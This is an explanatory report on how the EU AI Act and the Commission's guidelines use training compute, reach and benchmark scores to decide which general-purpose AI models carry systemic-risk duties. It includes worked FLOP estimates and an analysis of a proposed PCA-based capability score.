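# Benchmark evidence in the governance of general-purpose AI models

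## What the law requires of general-purpose AI models and where benchmarks enter

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently and can be built into other firms' products. Familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The European Union regulates general-purpose models through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act places duties on every company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, which it calls a "provider", and considerably more on providers of the most capable models. Applying these rules therefore requires assessing how capable a model is, and the Act lists benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, among the ways to do this.

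Article 3(63), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, broadly defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however it reaches customers. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. It does cover models from companies outside the EU once they make them available on the Union market, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside another product, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

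### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Here is an item of the multiple-choice kind, made up for illustration:

> A sealed, rigid tank holds an ideal gas at 300 kelvin. A heater raises the gas to 600 kelvin. What happens to the pressure?
> (A) It halves. (B) It stays the same. (C) It doubles. (D) It quadruples.

The answer key has C. A program sends the question to the model, reads the letter in the reply and awards one point for C and nothing for any other answer. If the benchmark has 1,000 items and the model gets 870 right, its score is 87%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 30% means almost nothing. In coding benchmarks, the model usually writes a program, and the grader runs it against a set of checks. A human expert or a second model marks open-ended answers.

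Benchmarks are one kind of model evaluation. Evaluators also test models in simulated environments, run trials that compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, and hire experts to try to make a model misbehave (red-teaming).

A benchmark measures, at best, what a model can do, but the risk a model poses also depends on factors such as how it is released. Suppose one company offers a model through a monitored service that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, and another publishes the same model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can strip out the refusals. The two get the same score on a biology benchmark that tests the underlying model, even though they do not pose the same danger. Recital 110, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the Act's original 2024 wording, ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities and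 reach, but also to misuse, reliability, security, autonomy, access to tools, how the provider releases the model, and how easily someone can remove its guardrails.

The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples in recital 110 include easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, failures of human control, discrimination and disinformation.

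The drafters, though, used capability as a proxy for risk when sorting models into tiers. They reason in recital 111 that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with "high-impact capabilities" belongs in the upper tier. These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative and rises whenever somebody releases a stronger model, so no fixed score on a fixed benchmark can express it for long.

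### The two tiers of duties

Article 53 contains the duties that all providers owe. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, an education-law reference, reproduces the article from the official consolidated text of July 2026. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models;
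- give firms that want to build on the model the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do;
- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Test results thus figure even in the lower tier, but the AI Office sees them only if it asks.

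Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

Open-source providers get a partial exemption. A provider does not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights along with information on architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. Under Recital 103, the exemption does not cover models that a provider monetises, for instance by charging for support. Nor does it cover models with systemic risk, which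 are subject to the same duties whether they are open or closed. According to Recital 112, early notice of open models with systemic risk matters because safeguards become harder to apply once the weights are public.

### Where test results enter the law

Test results can matter at seven points, in roughly the order in which a provider would meet them.

1. Whether the model is general-purpose at all. The definition turns on competent performance across many tasks, which is a thing one could test. In practice the Commission uses a shortcut based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that went into training. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Testing has stayed in the background as a research question.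 The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, assembled a pool of outside experts in September 2024, and one of the six reports in the series that the European Commission (2025) announced sets out a framework for deciding which models are general-purpose.

2. Whether the model has high-impact capabilities. This is where benchmarks appear by name. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the current text: a model belongs in the upper tier if it has such capabilities, judged by appropriate technical tools and methodologies, "including indicators and benchmarks". The article identifies no particular benchmark and no score. It does contain a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. Read literally, a model below that line also qualifies if it matches the best models, and under Article 52 its provider must then notify the Commission within two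 weeks. But the provider has no official test against which to check. The Commission can supply one by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Recital 111 sets a demanding standard for whatever it picks: the benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

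3. Whether the Commission designates the model itself. It can place a model in the upper tier on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point 2. The criteria are in Annex XIII. They start, in the copy in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, with the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. They go on to capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools, as the European Commission notes in its questions and answers. A benchmark result is one consideration among several here, and a modest score need not protect a model that a great many businesses use. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons, and new test results would be an obvious candidate.

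4. Whether the provider can argue its way out. A provider whose model meets the condition in point 2 may submit arguments, together with its notification, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines tie those arguments to the model's capabilities, on the account in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The burden of proof sits with the provider, and if the arguments are too thin the Commission must reject them.

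5. What the provider writes down. The technical documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities under Article 53 must include the results of the model's evaluation, unless the open-source exemption applies. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, based on available public protocols and tools or on other methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it. The description must also cover the criteria and metrics, according to the copy in Springlex's *Annex 11*. A bare score is not enough, then. The Commission may also lay down measurement methods to make the documentation comparable and verifiable, but the items that Article 53(5) singles out for this are compute and energy use, not test scores.

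6. How the provider evaluates its own model. Article 55 calls for protocols that are both standardised and at the state of the art, and these two demands pull against each other. Agreeing on a standard test takes time, during which the models improve and people find better ways to test them. The article mentions adversarial testing explicitly and benchmarks not at all, so a provider that ran only benchmarks would fall short.

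7. What the Commission finds when it tests. Article 92, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces, lets the AI Office evaluate a model in two situations: when the information it has obtained from the provider is not enough to judge compliance, and when it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules for these evaluations, which Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) describes as covering, among other things, access to models through programming interfaces.

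None of these provisions sets a pass mark. Test results help decide which duties apply at the first four points, and at the last three they are evidence of how well a provider has met its duties. At those three, a high score on a dangerous capability is a reason to look at the safeguards but is not itself a breach.

The provider's interest also changes from one point to the next. A company benefits from a low score when it wants to stay out of the upper tier, and from a high score when it is selling the model. At most of the seven points, the provider also runs the tests, or at least knows the most about how the model behaves in them.

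### The Code of Practice

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are short and general, and a term such as "standardised protocols" can be read in many ways. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to spell out these duties in more detail. The Commission and the member states have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The third chapter matters most for test results because it requires signatories to set out in advance, in a Safety and Security Framework, how they will use such results to make decisions.

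When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, the list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety and security chapter alone. Meta refused to sign, on the ground that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list. (A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, has drawn more than 180 signatories, a figure in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) that is easy to mistake for support for this one.)

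A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright. Signing does not create a formal presumption of conformity, because the Act gives that only to providers that follow a harmonised European standard, and the Code is not one.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

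The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which covers fines for their providers, was delayed, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. For a year, providers therefore had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

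Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Its best-known provisions postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The omnibus does not delay the rules for general-purpose models. It does not change Articles 51 to 55, Article 92 or Annexes XI to XIII, so every duty and every entry point for test results described above remains as enacted in 2024.

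The changes that do affect these models concern supervision. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a binding implementing act. It must instead assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish that assessment. The legislators explain in recital 41 that codes have limited legal effect anyway. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, a leftover from the old procedure, but the same recital makes clear that providers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. With some sectoral exceptions, the AI Office also becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so that one authority oversees both the model and the product.

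## Deciding which models carry extra duties by compute, reach or capability

A provider usually has to work out whether its model belongs in the upper tier before the model exists, by estimating how much computation the training will take. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the European Commission and can argue in the same notification that the model should stay out of the tier. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold to the tier. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain this process. They do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

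### Estimating the training compute

The Commission lets providers choose their method and describes two. One counts hardware: multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they actually reached. The other works from the design of the model. For a standard large language model it comes down to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes in training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, explain where the six comes from. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, so another four. Some models switch on only part of their parameters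 for each token, and for those P covers only the active part.

Two open models from 2024 fall on either side of the line:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × P × D | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | nearly four times the line |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | up to 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | about a fifth below it |

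Two checks support the Llama figure. Erben and colleagues did a fuller calculation that allows for the long texts in part of the training and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. The hardware method also gives a plausible training time. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak, the chips would need roughly 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25.

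The table puts Qwen2.5-72B below the threshold, but estimation error could change that. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in a provider's estimate, and adding 30% to 7.8 × 10^24 gives just over 10^25. Across 23 models, estimates from the hardware and design methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is also enough to put a model of this size over the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose requiring providers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean. If the hardware figure for Qwen2.5-72B were 1.4 times the design figure, the mean would be about 9.2 × 10^24, still below the threshold. The Commission did not adopt this rule, so a provider close to the threshold can choose the method that gives the result it prefers, as long as it documents its assumptions and believes the result.

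Then there is the matter of which computation to count. The general rule in the guidelines is that everything contributing to the model's capabilities counts, with some exceptions:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Any computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including the samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
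| Training the separate models whose weights the provider merges or builds on | Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train this one (distillation) |
| Fine-tuning | Failed experiments, and training auxiliary models that score answers |

These choices can determine whether a model crosses the compute threshold. Suppose a provider combines ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model. The total is 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, which here is 10^25 FLOP, because they reason that combining models mostly reuses existing capabilities. They admit that this could let a provider hide computation.

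### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

The provider should first estimate the model's training compute before the main training run, since by then it has already allocated the chips. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the compute to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking the model's compute. The Commission counts all work the provider does on a model after the main run starts, including updates after release, as part of the same model, so a model can cross the threshold after launch.

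The European Commission considers that only compute triggers the duty to notify until it adopts a delegated act with further benchmarks or indicators, although the literal wording of Articles 51 and 52 may suggest otherwise. The provider of a small but very capable model therefore has the duties of the upper tier without having to notify the Commission.

Because notification comes early, a provider that wants to contest the classification has to predict how capable its model will be. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the final training run, a developer knows with enough certainty that it will exceed the compute threshold. Nobody can test the model at that stage. The Commission therefore accepts benchmark results that are "actual or forecasted", and asks providers to submit them. Providers can forecast results by, for instance, extrapolating from smaller models.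 The Commission also strongly advises them to describe the architecture, the data, the training techniques and the tools the model will use. Their arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission takes into account how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

Even excellent planned filters against misuse do not exempt a provider from the duties in Article 55, because the Commission regards such safeguards as a way of meeting those duties. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and they end only when the provider learns that the Commission has accepted them. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

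The passage of time may help, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. If that pace continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 would use 16 to 25 times as much compute as those of mid-2024. A provider whose new model barely exceeds 10^25 FLOP could then fairly argue that the model is far from the frontier, provided that its benchmark results support this.

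### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model in two situations. In the first, the model has crossed the threshold and its provider has failed to notify the Commission, which can also bring a fine. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. In the second, the Commission concludes that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the top models, and the duties apply once the provider learns of the decision. To reach this conclusion, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces in full. The criteria vary a good deal in how measurable they are today.

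| Criterion | Measurable today? |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Yes. The provider knows it; outsiders know it if the weights are public. |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Size, yes, in tokens. Quality has no agreed measure. |
| (c) Training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy | Yes, within the margins above. |
| (d) Types of input and output, with the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | The types, yes. The guidelines set no such thresholds. |
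| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | In part. Many tests exist, but the annex does not choose among them. |
| (f) Reach, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | Yes for a provider's own accounts; hard for an open model that many firms host. |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | As for (f), but the annex sets no number. |

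The annex assigns no weights to its criteria, and the only number it gives is 10,000 business users. Criterion (e) matters most for a small but strong model, which could look unremarkable on parameters, data and compute. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a proposal to combine several benchmark scores into one capability measure, which could fill this gap.

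The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025. Article 52 also requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually appear there. Neither the guidelines nor the Commission's Q&A document on them names a designated model or gives the number of models above the threshold. Both date from around the time the duties began to apply, so they cannot show whether the Commission has designated any models since. The threshold remains at 10^25 in the Commission's current text of Article 51.

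Only forecasts of the number of models are available. Erben and colleagues projected the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates range from 25 to 2,007 models. That range is too wide for the AI Office to work out how many evaluators to hire.

### The argument over compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that need oversight and further scrutiny. It correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Erben and colleagues add that it tracks cost, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. Heim co-authored both works, so their agreement is not independent support. A benchmark has none of these advantages before training. Providers can also influence a benchmark result more easily than they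 can reduce compute, since training a very large model requires a very large number of chips.

Training compute correlates with capability, but only loosely. Erben and colleagues present data from the research group Epoch AI on 231 language models, in which larger training runs went with better prediction of the next token. Compute is less closely linked to performance on the tasks people use models for. It is some guide to average performance over many tasks but an unreliable guide to any single one, and a regulator may care about a single task, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

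Critics can also point to several ways of making a model more capable without moving the count much:

- **Distillation and better data.** A 1.3-billion-parameter model went from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data that took about 2% of its original training compute. And if a provider distils a large model into a small one, the large model's training does not count at all.
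- **Reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the training that came after the main run, and the gains in reasoning were out of proportion to that share.
- **Thinking time.** OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models do better when they compute for longer before answering. That computation happens when somebody uses the model, so it never enters the training total.

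Erben and colleagues, who report all these cases, respond that these techniques work best on a model that has already had a great deal of training, so the strongest models still require large compute. They add that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models rather than to save money, and that the threshold need not be perfect because the Commission can designate models that fall below it. They concede that compute would fail as an early warning if developers stopped enlarging their base models and improved them only through later training that uses little compute, but writing in 2025, they saw no sign of this.

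The first two replies give good reason to expect the very strongest models to be above the threshold. They don't show that a model below it is weak, because reproducing earlier frontier capabilities takes less and less compute. The case for the threshold therefore depends heavily on designation, and designating a small model depends on capability tests under criterion (e), so a regulator using a compute threshold will still eventually need good benchmarks.

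The choice of threshold raises the same problem. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because they think 10^25 captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would aim to cover the top 10 to 20 models and review the threshold twice a year. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude Llama 3.1 405B and spare the AI Office a lot of work, but more models would then be covered only if the Commission designated them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that if the aim were instead to cover every model at a given level of capability, the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient. Whether to raise or lower it depends on whether the Commission wants to see what is new at the frontier or to supervise every dangerous model. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which fits the first aim better. Lawmakers in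 the United States and South Korea have set their own compute thresholds.

### Reach as a separate ground

A model can also matter because many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type into a chatbot but not those who only read an article that someone else generated with one, because otherwise every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

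Their concern is bias. If a chatbot leans slightly against some policy whenever a user asks about it, one conversation hardly matters, but millions of them could shift public opinion, even if the model is far from the frontier. The authors accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but argue that its harms are "almost certainly materialising right now", while the probability of catastrophic harms remains in dispute. They present this as a threat model and do not measure the harm.

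Counting users is fairly easy for whoever runs the service. Röttger and colleagues propose that every company that serves more than a threshold number of users, however small the company itself, report three monthly figures for each model it offers, including models that others developed:

- registered users who send more than a set number of requests through a website or app;
- unregistered users, counted by internet address;
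- users who call the model through a programming interface.

The Commission would add up the figures across companies. This matters most for open models, which dozens of hosts may offer. The figures would include both overcounts and undercounts. A person who uses the same model through two services may be counted twice, and a single API account may belong to an app with a million users, although the app's own report should then include those users. The authors reject simpler measures such as download counts and social media mentions, which measure popularity and are easy to inflate, and surveys, because respondents rarely know which version of a model they are using.

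They suggest a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and would treat reach as relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. Annex XIII sets a much lower threshold, with a presumption that applies at 10,000 business users. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one business user may serve many people, but a moderately successful commercial model could reach 10,000 business users without approaching millions of users.

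Using reach alone raises serious objections. It would bring in providers of ordinary models and could draw the AI Office's attention away from the most dangerous ones. Some of the extra duties, such as protecting the weights from theft, also do little about a biased chatbot. Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the duties are general enough to work for bias too, since a provider can assess and report it like any other risk. They leave open whether the Act would permit the monthly reporting.

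The legal basis for using reach is also mixed. Recital 111 treats significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for an "impact" equivalent to those capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot override an article. Reach is therefore safer as a supporting reason for designating a fairly capable model than as the only reason for designating a weak one. Reach also cannot be measured early enough to replace compute, because a model has no users until its release.

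### Lower-tier models and modified models

The Commission also uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The indicator is 10^23 FLOP, for language models and for models that generate images or video from text. The Commission chose this number because it is typical for a model with one billion parameters, the size that recital 98 mentions, trained on a lot of data. The consultation draft had set it at 10^22, and the AI Office at the time considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

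A model's capabilities override its training compute in deciding whether it is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is above the compute threshold but is not general-purpose, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A model below the threshold can qualify if its range is unusually broad. The Commission has left open using benchmarks for this decision later. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to do so with a method called ADeLe, which rates how demanding each test question is.

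The second decision concerns companies that modify another company's model. Such a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. The new provider then has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

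A third of the original model's training compute is a high threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B it comes to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or training on some 5.2 trillion further tokens. The Allen Institute for AI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some 25,000 times less, for the stage of training that taught its Tülu 405B, a modified Llama, to prefer better answers. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it forward-looking. The criterion exempts thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it also exempts anyone who strips out a model's refusals, which takes very little computation and can change the risk far more than training on another trillion tokens of web text.

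Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest looking at the change in behaviour instead. They describe two ways to measure it. The one they prefer scores both versions in four broad areas, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, and adds up the differences. If a model goes from levels 4, 4, 3 and 3 to levels 4, 4, 3 and 5, the distance is 2. The other compares the two versions question by question on a multiple-choice benchmark and corrects for agreement by chance:

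κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the rate at which two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If the two versions agree at a rate of 0.9 and the expected agreement is 0.6, κ is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.75. A value of 1 means that they answer identically, and 0 means that they are no more alike than unrelated models. In both cases, the authors leave policymakers to decide how much change makes a new model.

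The Commission cares about significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and behaviour is closer to these than compute is. The preferred measure would still miss some of the worst cases. Its four areas do not include knowledge of biology or willingness to help an attacker, so a modification that added either could leave the scores almost unchanged. The question-by-question method could catch such a modification, but only if the benchmark included questions that tested for it. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest that future work add a profile of those tendencies.

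## Calculating a capability score from benchmark results

Under Annex XIII, the Commission must consider benchmark results when it designates a model, but several scores for one model still have to be turned into a yes-or-no decision. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a method for this for the Joint Research Centre in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They combine a model's benchmark results into a single capability score and compare it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. A model that scores at least as high as the reference model counts as having high-impact capabilities.

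The three are outside experts, and their advice does not bind the Commission. But it is specific enough to check, because they published their formula and the scores of 33 models.

### From several scores to one

The proposal names six benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro:** exam questions from many subjects, with ten answer options each.
- **GPQA-diamond:** science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
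- **MATH-level-5:** the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems.
- **HumanEval:** short programming exercises.
- **SWE-bench Verified:** real faults in open-source software that the model has to repair. The authors would use 50 of the 500 tasks to save money.
- **MLE-bench:** machine-learning engineering projects, in a reduced "lite" version.

The worked example uses only the first four.

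Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. Suppose you plot each model as a dot, with its MMLU-Pro score on the horizontal axis and its GPQA-diamond score on the vertical axis. The dots form a long cloud that rises to the right. A straight line through the cloud, along its longest direction, captures most of the difference between the models, so a model's position on that line can stand in for both scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds this line, called the first principal component. The same method works with four benchmarks.

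In the example, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation among the models' scores, and the next two for 18% and 6%. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first as "general capabilities". They take the idea from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found in 2024 that three components explained 97% of the variation on a different set of benchmarks and that the resulting capability measure rose with the logarithm of compute.

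The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the chosen benchmarks on a wide range of models, weak ones included.
2. Standardise each score: subtract the average of all the models on that benchmark and divide by their spread (the standard deviation). A ten-point lead then counts for more on a benchmark where the models are close together.
3. Find the first component, which gives each benchmark a weight.
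4. Multiply each standardised score by its weight and add up the results. A model that is average on everything gets zero.
5. Set the cut-off at the reference model's score.

Steps 2 to 4 look like this for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used as the reference. The averages come from the 33 published rows, and the spreads are derived from the published weights.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Average | Spread | Lead, in spreads | Weight | Contribution |
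|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 0.574 | 0.203 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 0.393 | 0.154 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 0.445 | 0.218 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 0.725 | 0.235 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The contributions add up to 0.99. Once the averages, spreads and weights are fixed, the whole calculation shrinks to one line that any provider can use:

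Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 − 5.25

GPT-4o's four results give 6.23 − 5.25, or 0.98. The published figure is 0.993, and the small gap comes from rounding the weights.

The weights in the table are nearly equal, and using a plain average instead doesn't change the outcome here. GPT-4o averages 63.8% across the four benchmarks, and the nine models that reach that average are the same nine that reach 0.993. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a simple average to track their score closely. They also offer a simplified version on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights that either come from PCA or reflect the regulator's own view of what matters. The simplified version looks like the better choice for a rule that companies have to apply and courts may have to review. PCA is still useful for checking that the benchmark scores rise and fall together.

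### Where the score and training compute disagree

The same 33 rows allow a comparison with the Act's compute presumption. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. The figures for the other two models are those calculated earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Capability score | Reaches GPT-4o's 0.993? |
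|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.827 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | No | 1.108 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.523 | No |

The two methods produce opposite results for all three models. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on all four benchmarks and used less than a tenth of the training compute. Yet the Commission's guidelines would require Meta, but not DeepSeek, to notify the Commission of its model.

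The number of models that the compute threshold misclassifies depends on the reference model. The choice of GPT-4o was arbitrary, as the authors say, and they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic for July 2025. The nearest entry to o1 in their data is o1-preview, which scores 2.792. If the cut-off is set at that score, none of the three models counts as having high-impact capabilities. The compute threshold then correctly excludes two of them and wrongly includes only Llama.

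Small changes in benchmark results can also move a model across the cut-off. Qwen2.5-72B clears it by 0.115, equivalent to about seven of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond. Mistral Large misses it by 0.051, or about three questions. Chance alone can change a result by that much, so a regulator using the score would need a margin of error around the cut-off, which the proposal does not include.

### How a broken test misjudged DeepSeek-R1

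DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same base as V3, so it should rank above V3. But the published table gives it a score of −2.658, third from the bottom and below several small models from 2023 and 2024.

The fault lay in the elicitation, meaning the prompts, settings and tools an evaluator uses to bring out a model's ability. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and in this test it repeatedly ran out of tokens before submitting anything, so it earned no points for those questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues disclose the failure, call R1 a special case and warn that there may be others they have not identified.

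DeepSeek's own paper on R1, from January 2025, reports far better results on the two benchmarks that appear in both places:

| Benchmark | Joint Research Centre proposal | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 49.9% | 84.0% |
| GPQA-diamond | 7.1% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek chose its own test conditions and had a reason to want high scores, but that can't account for a gap of 64 points. If we use DeepSeek's figures for R1 on these two benchmarks and assume it only matches GPT-4o in mathematics and coding, the formula gives about 2.15. R1's score then rises from far below the cut-off to more than twice the cut-off.

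The problem was visible even without DeepSeek's paper. GPQA-diamond questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. R1 got 7.1%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, got 1.5%. Scores this far below chance nearly always mean something went wrong with the test. Other rows look odd too. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview. The authors filled a few gaps in their data with estimates, which may explain some of the strange values.

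These errors also affect every other model's score, because the averages, spreads and weights depend on the whole table. R1 and QwQ are two of the 33 models but account for nearly a third of the variance on GPQA-diamond. Without them, the spread would be smaller and each point on that benchmark would count for more.

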